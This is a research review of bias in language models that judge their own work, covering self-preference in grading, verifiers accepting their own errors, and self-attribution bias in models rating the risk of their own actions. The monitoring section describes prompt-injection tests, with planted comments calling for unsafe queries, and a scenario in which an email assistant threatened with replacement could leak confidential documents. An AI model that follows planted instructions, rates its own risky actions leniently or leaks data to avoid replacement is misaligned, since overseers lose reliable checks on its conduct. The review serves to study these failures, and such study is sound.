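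The recognition explanation predicts this, but the cause could also run the other way. If judges tend to claim whatever looks good to them as their own, as Davidson and colleagues found, then a judge that overlooks a bug will be more likely both to pass the program and to claim it. Programs that the judge wrongly claims, but another model wrote, could help separate the two explanations. If believing it wrote a program makes the judge lenient, it should be lenient with these programs too, even when it has found the same bug in a copy it didn't claim.

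### Familiarity

Researchers measure how familiar a text is to a model by its perplexity. The model reads the text one token at a time, and at each step we note the probability that it had given to the token that actually comes next. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is lower when a model gives the tokens of a text higher probabilities. If a model gives each token of a three-token reply a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 instead, the perplexity is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by drawing tokens to which it gave high probabilities.

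*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people ask a question and vote for the better of two models' answers. When the voters had preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they had preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Some of this gap may not be bias. GPT-4 had won 88% of these votes, so the few it lost were probably closer contests.

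To find the cause, the researchers used six open models, because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with the human votes in each group. Most judges tended to choose the answer with the lower perplexity, and four of the six had a clearly stronger tendency to do so than people did. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed it too.

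Wataoka and colleagues compared pairs of answers that included the judge's own with pairs that didn't. For four of the six judges, an answer's chance of winning depended on the difference in perplexity between the two answers and hardly at all on whether the judge had written it. They conclude that self-preference is a preference for familiar text. This would also explain why judges favour related models, since text from a model with similar training probably has low perplexity for the judge too.

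The six judges were small models from 2023, with at most 13 billion weights, and didn't include GPT-4, by far the most biased judge in the study. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was applying its own policy on how to answer, which is more a matter of standards than of how probable the words are. In one conversation, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

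Pombal and colleagues tested the role of familiarity in newer models by sorting the answers each judge saw into four groups by perplexity. In the lowest-perplexity group, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook failed tests in their own programs as in unrelated models' programs (margin of error 1.10 to 2.61). So familiarity probably doesn't explain all of the bias in programming, although a judge's own programs may still have been somewhat more familiar to it than the others in the group. For the medical conversations, the ratio in this group was only 1.03, and for simple instructions there was no clear bias.

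### Labels

The simplest way to test whether beliefs about authorship matter is to keep the text the same and change what the judge learns about its author. Panickssery and colleagues did this by swapping the labels on their news summaries, which covered two sets of articles. On one set, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. On the other set, and with Llama 2, the labels made no clear difference.

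Labels with real model names have a drawback because the names also carry reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores whichever model was judging, and "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. If we looked only at Claude's scores, we might mistake this effect for self-preference.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided names. They also avoided differences in writing style by having the models choose from ready-made sentences. Each of ten models made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences. All ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

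Without labels, some judges scored their own selections much higher than other models' selections, and some much lower. This was mostly because some selections were better and some judges were more generous. Two judges gave nearly everything the same few scores. With those two removed and the differences in quality and generosity accounted for, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

The researchers then took selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled them either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Scores averaged 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the other, and all ten judges showed this effect. Whether the label was true made almost no difference. Selections with the "own" label averaged 4.92 when the judge had made them and 4.91 when it hadn't.

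| Judge | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |

The table shows how each judge's scores changed from those it gave without a label. Claude raised its scores for answers labelled as its own, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for answers labelled as another model's, and Gemini did both. Six of the ten judges followed Gemini's pattern.

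In a second experiment, the judges scored research proposals. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12, so the label did not raise every score.

Chae and colleagues also take their results as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had characteristic choices that should have been familiar to it. A simple classifier could identify the model behind 51% of selections, against 10% by chance. But familiarity in Wataoka's sense is about wording, and here every sentence came from the same ready-made list. Removing differences in wording may have removed what makes judges favour their own answers in ordinary use. The experiment shows that labels can bias a judge, but it doesn't test how a judge treats ordinary text without a label.

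Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, compared the effects of text and label directly. Three models wrote 90 texts, including essays and reports, and a current model from each writer's family judged them, giving scores from 0 to 10. The only information about the author was in the filename, such as "Document_from_Claude". The first column of numbers shows how much a judge favoured its own family's texts when the filename named nobody, after adjusting for the texts' general quality and the judge's generosity. The second shows how much higher the judge scored those texts when the filename named its own family rather than a rival.

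| Judge | Effect of own family's text | Effect of own family's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |

For all three judges, the text affected scores far more than the label did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its own family's texts down, and its label effect could easily be due to chance. Label effects were small on average but varied widely between documents. In a separate test with four documents that Popov had written, Claude's own label lowered the score of a book extract by 0.56 points compared with rival labels, but raised that of a sample exam answer by 0.75 points.

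### False identities

A judge can use a label like "Document_from_Claude" to favour itself only if it knows it is Claude. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that models don't always know which model they are. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two model names next to each. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched their own name with the pleasant words and the rival's with the unpleasant ones 87% to 98% of the time.

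When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the preference vanished, probably because the API lacks the website's system prompt, which identifies the model as ChatGPT. When asked through the API which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o replied that it was Claude 2.0.

This let the researchers give the model any identity. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini on 94% of the words when the system prompt said it was ChatGPT, and on 0.2% when the prompt said it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference also reversed when the prompt said it was Claude, but it showed no clear preference when the prompt said it was GPT.

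The assigned identity also affected more practical judgments, though much less. GPT-4o rated proposals for security software on a seven-point scale. When the prompt gave its true identity, it gave 5.74 to software built on GPT and 5.62 to the same software built on Gemini. When the prompt said it was Gemini, it gave the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. In 20 of 24 such tests, which also covered job candidates and a medical chatbot, the models significantly favoured the option associated with the identity in their prompt.

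One objection is that the models were only playing a role. The researchers added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, and the preferences hardly changed. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a model could still be playing a Gemini that has been asked to be fair. More importantly for AI judges, no model graded its own answers in these tests. They show that a model favours a name it takes to be its own, but not that this is why it overrates its own work.

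In the medical study, naming the model that wrote each answer lowered the average bias from 1.24 places to 1.15, which suggests that naming the author doesn't usually increase bias. The names may have had so little effect because the judges didn't recognise their own. The prompt told each judge to act as an expert US physician and didn't say which model it was. The label that Chae and colleagues used, "your own selection", leaves no such doubt. But Bai and colleagues found that models can generally identify the family they belong to, so failure to recognise their own names is at best part of the explanation.

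### What the explanations leave out

When answers are unlabelled, beliefs about authorship can explain a judge's bias only if the judge recognises its own text. This seems unlikely as a general explanation because models do poorly on recognition tests, although judges may pick up on signs of authorship that they can't report. Recognition also doesn't easily explain family preference, because a judge that favours a related model's answer would have to mistake it for its own or recognise that a related model wrote it.

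The familiarity explanation doesn't require the judge to know anything about the author, so it fits the unlabelled experiments better. But it can't explain why a label changes the score of an identical text. It also predicts that nearly every judge will favour itself, because a model's own text is nearly always familiar to it. Yet Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its own family's writing down, and nine of the 20 judges in the chat comparisons by Yang, Hu and colleagues disfavoured their own answers.

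Recognition doesn't easily explain these self-critical judges either. In the label experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 gave extra credit to selections labelled as its own, which suggests that Claude should score its own writing higher if it recognises it. That experiment used a different Claude model and a different task, so the two results may not conflict, but no one has yet shown why some judges are harder on their own answers.

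Lehr and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that a model may write in a certain style because it considers that style good. The judge would then favour its own answers because they meet its standards, without needing to recognise them as its own. GPT-4's preference for its cautious list of blue items looks like an example of this. Shared standards could also explain why judges favour related models, and why the bias in the medical study persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria. They can't explain the effect of labels, and they explain a self-critical judge only if it writes in a style it doesn't consider good.

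A judge's taste explains little of its bias in programming, where a program either passes a test or fails it. The judge may misunderstand the problem in the same way it did when it wrote the program, and so approve its own bug whether or not it recognises the code.

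## Do models catch their own errors as well as other models' errors?

If a model repeats its misunderstandings when it checks an answer, it would accept its own wrong answers more readily than other models'. We can call this tendency own-error acceptance. It matters most for verifiers, because a system usually passes along whatever its verifier accepts.

### What a verifier adds

A verifier's true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Verifier gain, as before, is precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus the solver's accuracy. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right, and two verifiers check all 100 answers.

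| Verifier | Correct answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 54 | 8 | 54/62 = 87% | 27 points |
| Lenient | 57 | 28 | 57/85 = 67% | 7 points |

The lenient verifier accepts slightly more of the correct answers, but it adds only about a quarter as much.

If $a$ is the solver's accuracy, $T$ the true acceptance rate and $F$ the false acceptance rate, the definition of gain rearranges to

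$$\text{Gain} = \frac{a(1-a)(T-F)}{aT+(1-a)F}$$

The gain is zero when $T$ equals $F$, because the verdict is then unrelated to whether the answer is correct. The gain also depends on the solver's accuracy. Suppose the strict verifier keeps its acceptance rates of 90% and 20% but checks a solver that gets 90 of 100 questions right. It accepts 81 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, so its precision rises to 98%. But its gain falls to 8 points, because the solver made few errors to remove.

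### Gains within and across families

Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain for 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on nine benchmarks. Their main comparison covers the 21 post-trained models. Each verifier reasoned in writing before giving its verdict. The researchers also let solvers try again, up to ten times, until the verifier accepted an answer, and the actual improvement closely followed the verifier gain.

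On average, verification helped least when models checked their own answers, more when they checked answers from their own model family, and most when they checked answers from other families. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which reason at length before answering, the gain from checking their own answers was close to zero. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Gains were larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

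The researchers also measured how similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Across 108 pairs from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and the verifiers' gain was smaller. The 24 same-family pairs showed the same rise in false acceptance, but their gains were too small to show a trend.

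Perplexity gave a similar result between families. When a verifier's perplexity on a solver's text was about 10% lower than usual for that solver, its false acceptance rate was about 5 percentage points higher and its gain about 2 points smaller. This fits the idea that models favour familiar text, but shared mistakes could also explain it, because a verifier that finds a solution familiar probably solves the problem in a similar way.

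Another explanation for the low gains, from Lu and colleagues, is that reasoning models already check themselves while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If Qwen3 has already caught the errors it can catch, a second check by the same model would add little, even if it treated its own answers the same as other models'.

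Differences in solver strength also distort the comparison. The results are averaged by verifier, so a strong model checking itself is checking a strong solver, while many of the solvers it checks from other families are much weaker. Under the gain formula, the same acceptance rates produce a larger gain with a weaker solver, as in the example above. False acceptance rates avoid this problem, but a strong solver's errors may be harder for any verifier to spot. To isolate how often models accept their own errors, every verifier has to judge the same wrong answers.

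### Six models and the same wrong answers

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Verification Mirage* with six small open models that can read images. The models answered questions from five medical image datasets, such as which organ an image shows or whether it contains a certain abnormality. An AI judge checked their answers against the reference answers, and a human expert agreed with the judge on 98 of 100 samples.

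The researchers then discarded the correct answers, leaving 20,394 wrong ones. All six models judged each one in a fresh context, with nothing to indicate which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgments, and every acceptance was a mistake.

Some of these models accept almost any answer they are given. The researchers took 68 cases in which Phi-4, one of the six, had accepted a "yes" or "no" answer, and proposed the opposite. Phi-4 accepted that too in 63 cases.

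To separate own-error acceptance from such general leniency, Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model, which in simplified form is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = v_j + g_i + s_j\,[i=j]$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that verifier $j$ accepts a wrong answer by model $i$, $v_j$ is the verifier's general leniency, and $g_i$ is how easily model $i$'s errors pass any verifier. The term $s_j$ applies only when the verifier wrote the answer. It is the same self-pairing effect as before, but six models provide enough pairings to estimate it separately for each verifier. The full version also adjusts for the dataset and for individual questions and answers.

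Each verifier's result is an odds ratio, $e^{s_j}$. The odds of acceptance are the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection, so a 50% acceptance rate means odds of 1. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises these odds to 2.32, a 70% acceptance rate.

| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors | A 50% acceptance rate would become |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 70% |
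| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 90% |

All six effects are statistically clear, but an odds ratio adds fewer percentage points when the acceptance rate is already high. For example, an odds ratio of 2.32 raises a rate of 80% only to 90%. The odds ratios also measure the effect on a given question, and the average effect over easy and hard questions is usually smaller.

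In a second experiment, all six models judged 1,200 answers, half of them correct. Averaged over the verifiers, models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, after adjustment for leniency and for the answers' source. But they also accepted their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct ones.

So more than half of the effect comes from models' general tendency to accept their own answers, right or wrong. The remaining 7.1 points (margin of error 2.2 to 12.0) are specific to errors and account for most of the reduction in verifier gain, which depends on the gap between the two acceptance rates. Much of this remainder comes from Gemma-4, which had a difference of 26 points. The other five models averaged 3.3 points, and Phi-4's difference was negative.

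This is the best evidence that models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors, because neither general leniency nor the difficulty of spotting each model's errors can explain the result. But it comes from small models and one kind of task, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a frontier model checking a program or a proof.

### Making the same mistake again

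The verifiers weren't told which model had written each answer, and the answers were short, so there was little style to recognise. A simpler explanation is that a verifier works out its own answer and accepts any answer that matches. It would then favour its own answers whether they were right or wrong, as these models did.

Jin and colleagues tested how often a model would repeat its mistake by hiding the wrong answer and asking the same model the question again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. In a stricter scoring of 1,503 such cases, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. Other models make some of the same errors, but the verifiers accepted their own errors more readily, which suggests that a model is more likely to repeat its own errors than other models are to make them.

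A model may also fail to correct an error that it can recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For example, the text "The answer is 3" followed the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?". The model pointed out the mistake when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

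Tsui measured the gap as the proportional drop in how often the model went on to reach the correct answer:

$$\text{Blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error is in its own output rather than from another source. If a model reaches the correct answer 80% of the time when the error comes from elsewhere and 28% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so these models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors.

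Training data probably explains much of this. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, are rare in ordinary instruction-training data but appear dozens of times in a typical example written by a reasoning model. Tsui further trained a model on 5,306 examples of errors and corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

The planted errors weren't the models' own, so the blind spot depends on where an error appears in the conversation rather than on who made it. In a separate test, Tsui showed models errors that they had really made and left uncorrected, this time in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is similar to the 8.3% of medical errors that models corrected on a second attempt, though the tasks were different. Moving an answer to a fresh context seems to help when the model is already able to correct the error, but models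 still miss most of the errors they make naturally.

### Five rounds of feedback

False acceptances do more harm when a system uses the verdicts as feedback. Jin and colleagues ran a loop, without any training, in which a model answered a question, a fresh run of the same model judged the answer, and the answering model tried again after seeing the verdict and explanation. They ran five rounds on each of 200 questions for each of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

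Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, while only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. A rejection often only delayed the acceptance of a wrong answer, because each new round gave the verifier another chance to accept one. By the fifth round, the verifier had accepted a wrong answer at least once in 87.7% of the cases that began with one.

Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. The prompt may be partly responsible, since its standard wording asked the model to "provide a corrected answer" regardless of the verdict. These loops had no verifier from another model family, so the results show that bad feedback can preserve errors, but not that another model would have given better feedback.

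### A different kind of check

The same model can be a better verifier if checking involves something other than solving the problem again. Jin and colleagues' MirageCheck procedure rechecks every answer the verifier has accepted. The model first answers the question again without being shown the accepted answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image, such as which side an abnormality is on. A fresh run answers that question from the image without being shown either original answer. Finally, another run decides which of the two answers the observation supports, without being told which one is under review.

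On one of the five datasets, this reduced false acceptance from 72% to 40% but raised the share of correct answers rejected from 15% to 31%. In the five-round loop, accuracy no longer fell, and the share of initially wrong cases with at least one false acceptance dropped to 42.7%. The model's weights hadn't changed, so the high false acceptance rate wasn't a fixed limit of the model. The procedure takes a lot of compute, about nine model calls per answer, and the researchers didn't test whether it reduces acceptance of the model's own errors in particular or false acceptance in general.

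In programming, the equivalent is to predict what a program will print and compare that with the expected output. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained models to do this without running the program. The training used records of real program runs, so it didn't rely on a model's opinion of its own work. The model then wrote a program, predicted its output on the problem's example tests, and decided whether to submit it or fix it. It could write up to ten versions.

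With this loop, Meta's coding model CWM solved 63.2% of the problems in one collection and 62.3% in another. A version of CWM trained only to solve problems, without the loop, solved 60.8% and 61.0%. But the loop lowered the scores of models without the special training. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 44.7% to 34.1% on the first collection and from 58.6% to 38.5% on the second. The researchers found that models without the training often predicted the output wrongly and ignored the feedback.

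The training doesn't seem to have given CWM any special ability to check its own programs. A version trained only to predict outputs was right 85% to 89% of the time on programs by another version of CWM, and 86% on programs by Qwen3-32B. The improvement came from a better method of checking, which worked about as well on another model's programs.

### Strong solvers and strong verifiers

The medical study used small models, but *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger ones on mathematical proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and experts spent over 500 hours marking their 1,860 steps. The experts marked 42% of the steps wrong, counting those that lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier error. Then 29 verifiers judged the same steps.

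Verifiers differed widely in how many errors they missed. The study's summary scores imply that GPT-5 accepted about 21% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56%, and Llama 3.3 70B about 90%. The weaker verifiers called almost every step correct, regardless of which model wrote it. A model probably needs a minimum level of mathematical ability to find any errors in such proofs, and a weak model from another family would be a poor replacement for a strong model that checks itself.

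How well the verifiers caught errors also depended on which model wrote the solution. The most natural explanation is that stronger solvers make subtler errors. All three verifiers, including Claude, found errors easiest to catch in the solutions of Claude, the weakest solver, which got only 4 of 72 fully correct. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's result may not reflect a tendency to accept its own errors. There could still be a smaller effect of self-checking that these differences between solvers obscure.

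Gemini did favour its own work when the steps were correct, accepting 93% of its own and 85% of GPT-5's. The medical models were also more likely to accept their own correct answers.

Even so, the three models were useful checkers of their own proofs. On most problems, a model's verdicts on its own steps were right more often than the steps themselves. A verifier that accepted every step would be right only as often as the steps were, so on those problems the models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

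### Code review

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by another model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 problems from LiveCodeBench, and each reviewed both sets of programs. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run any code, and had to return a final program. The table shows how many of the final programs passed all the tests.

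| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The two same-model results average 87.9%, and the two cross-family results average 86.2%. The 1.7-point difference in favour of self-review amounts to two problems out of 116 and could easily be chance. The choice of reviewer mattered more, as programs passed 90.5% of the time after a review by Claude and 83.6% after one by GPT-5.5.

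Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failed programs but only 3 of its own 10. This gap alone doesn't show that Claude is blind to its own errors, because GPT-5.5 also repaired only 3 of Claude's 10. Claude's errors were apparently hard for both models. Also, not every repair involved finding a bug. In one case, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test software from reading the program.

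As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 did most of its harm by changing programs that already worked. It broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs and 6 of its own 83, while Claude broke 3 of its own and 5 of GPT-5.5's. The reviewers always had to return a complete program, which may have encouraged unnecessary rewriting.

Even a reviewer that can run the code can be too strict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent accepted none of 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. In 168 cases it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the program as given just once, so testing the original programs contributed little to its perfect record on the faulty ones.

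Another model might be worth using because it notices different errors, even if it doesn't notice more. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines errors found with false alarms, Claude scored 28.6 when it reviewed the work in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 scored 32.1 with the same instructions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Claude did better on code and GPT-5.4 on tutorials, though Song didn't test whether those differences could be due to chance.

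In the main comparison, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, so much of the improvement may come from adding a stronger reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors in the documents where both reviews worked, compared with 57% for the mixed pair, and chance could explain that difference.

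The comparison depends heavily on which runs are included, since three rounds of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors. An automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found, partly by looking for Korean keywords. Because 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, it may have missed some of the errors Claude found. According to Song's logs, Claude had planted the errors on instruction, so they weren't mistakes it had failed to notice while writing.

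## Do models judge the risk of their own actions too leniently?

A model that checks its work in a fresh context can miss an error because it would make the same mistake again. If it checks an action in the same conversation where it acted, it may also be lenient because the action appears there as its own. Khullar and colleagues call this leniency self-attribution bias.

Asking a model to judge the risk of its own actions is tempting because it takes little extra compute. When a coding agent finishes a change, the user can ask it whether the change is safe to merge. The extra question reuses stored computation, as a fork in Claude Code does. Confessions, a method in which a model reports on its own conduct after a task, also rely on a follow-up question.

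### Where the action appears

Khullar and colleagues compared three formats in which a model rates an action. In the baseline, the user presents the action in a new conversation, for example as a proposed patch (a change to a program). In the previous-turn format, the action appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

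They also varied who produced the action. In "on-policy" tests, the model rated an action it had generated itself. In "off-policy" tests, the action came from another model, a person or a fixed collection, and the researchers could place it in the model's turn as though the model had written it. Comparing the two shows whether a format raises scores for reasons unrelated to authorship. If a follow-up question raises scores only because it sounds less critical than a request to review a proposed patch, it should raise the scores of other models' patches just as much.

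The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5. In the first coding task, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that check whether a patch works, then rated how correct each patch was. The researchers chose issues that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve, so there would be plenty of faulty patches to judge.

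The second coding task used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads. The researchers added code comments that seemed to come from the project's maintainers and called for unsafe practices, such as writing database queries that an attacker could hijack. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions. The model then rated the security risk of each patch or decided whether to approve it.

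Two more tasks involved computer use. In one, the models rated actions they hadn't chosen, because the 200 scenarios were ready-made. Half of these scenarios were about phishing or scam emails. In the other task, an assistant handled a company's email while under threat of replacement, and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

### How much the ratings changed

For the patches with test results, the researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. Their measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

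$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose a monitor rates two passing patches 8 and 9, and two failing patches 3 and 5. Both passing patches are rated above both failing ones, so the AUROC is 1. If the monitor adds a point to all four ratings, the AUROC stays at 1. But if it raises only the second failing patch, from 5 to 8, that patch ties with a passing one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC falls to 3.5 out of 4 pairs, or 0.875.

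| Format | AUROC, on-policy | AUROC, off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation (baseline) | 0.99 | not given |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In a new conversation, the monitor put about 1 in 100 pairs of patches in the wrong order. When it rated its own patch in the same turn it wrote it, this rose to about 11 in 100. A uniform rise in scores couldn't have caused this increase. Ratings rose more for failing patches, where a monitor most needs to be strict, than for passing ones.

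The paper is inconsistent about which model gave these ratings. The text says the monitor was Claude Sonnet 4. But according to the caption of the figure it cites, GPT-5 rated its own patches in the on-policy test, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the off-policy test. If the caption is right, the two columns of the table compare different monitors, which may explain some of the gap between them. The columns instead have the same monitor but different patches if the text is right. Neither possibility affects the fall within the on-policy column, where only the format changes.

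The bias also affected security decisions. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted instructions if the patch appeared as the monitor's own work. The increase in approvals was largest in the previous-turn format.

In the email task, some ratings reversed completely, as Claude Opus 4's did for a leaked document. Such reversals were uncommon, but they were 5 to 10 times as frequent as reversals in the opposite direction. Random variation alone should produce some imbalance, since a risk rating that starts high has more room to fall than to rise.

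Every model showed the bias in at least one setting, though not in all of them. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated the security of its code reduced the bias in some cases, but not consistently. Khullar and colleagues suggest that the bias weakened in those cases because long reasoning makes the conversation less like the one in which the model wrote the code.

### Turns and labels

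To test whether authorship mattered, the researchers had models rate one another's patches as well as their own. The bias appeared mostly when a model rated its own work. When the researchers placed another model's patch in the rater's own earlier turn, as if the rater had written it, the scores often rose only slightly or not at all. So the wording of the follow-up question can't explain most of the effect in coding.

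Telling the monitor who wrote the patch had much less influence. In new conversations, the researchers told the monitor that it had written an unsafe patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average risk ratings in these three cases were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. The ratings fell well below that range when the patch was in the model's own turn, even though the prompt didn't state who had written it.

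This result is closer than it seems to that of Chae and colleagues, who found that the label "your own selection" raised judges' scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. A difference of up to half a point out of ten could include a label effect nearly that large. In *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex graded 25 short Python programs with labels that named Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent clearly favoured its own company's label, but Claude preferred code it was told a person had written.

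The same monitor model gave the same patch a lower score in a new conversation, so its leniency toward a patch in its own earlier turn isn't due to a lack of ability. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to commitment bias in people, who often persist with a failing plan because they started it. They suggest that training a model to behave like a coherent agent may have a similar effect, so that its earlier turn acts as a commitment.

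Another possibility is that the rest of the conversation makes the action look reasonable. When a model writes a patch, its context contains everything that led to the patch, which may also lead it to rate the patch favourably. Another model's patch would fit that context less well. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

They also don't explain why Tsui found a large blind spot with planted errors, when self-attribution bias was usually weak for text the model hadn't written. One difference is that Tsui measured whether a model would correct itself without being asked, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating. Asking for a rating may be enough to make a model examine work it would otherwise have continued.

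Authorship doesn't explain everything in the computer-use tasks either. In the 200 ready-made scenarios, ratings shifted in the models' favour even though the models hadn't chosen the actions. Similarly, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. It seems that an action can look safer to a model when it appears in the model's own turn, even if the model didn't choose it, but that the effect is usually stronger if it did.

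### What a new conversation fixes

The simplest remedy is to copy the action and the relevant transcript into a new conversation before asking for a rating. Some evidence that this works comes from a discussion of Khullar and colleagues' online summary, where they shared the ratings for every pair of models in a coding task. Models went easier on their own actions than on other models' actions in the previous-turn format, but showed little systematic leniency in new conversations.

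The reader also noticed that nearly all the other models scored GPT-5's patches lower than GPT-5-nano's, even though GPT-5-nano is a much smaller model. If the ratings don't reflect quality well, they may not be precise enough to reveal a small preference either. Starting a new conversation also doesn't stop a model from repeating its own mistakes, as the medical verifiers did.

Still, the format matters when developers test a monitor before using it. They often test on a fixed set of examples, which they can label once and reuse. These examples usually come from people or other models, so the test is off-policy. In the coding task, a follow-up question had an AUROC of 0.99 in such a test, but only 0.89 to 0.92 on the model's own patches.

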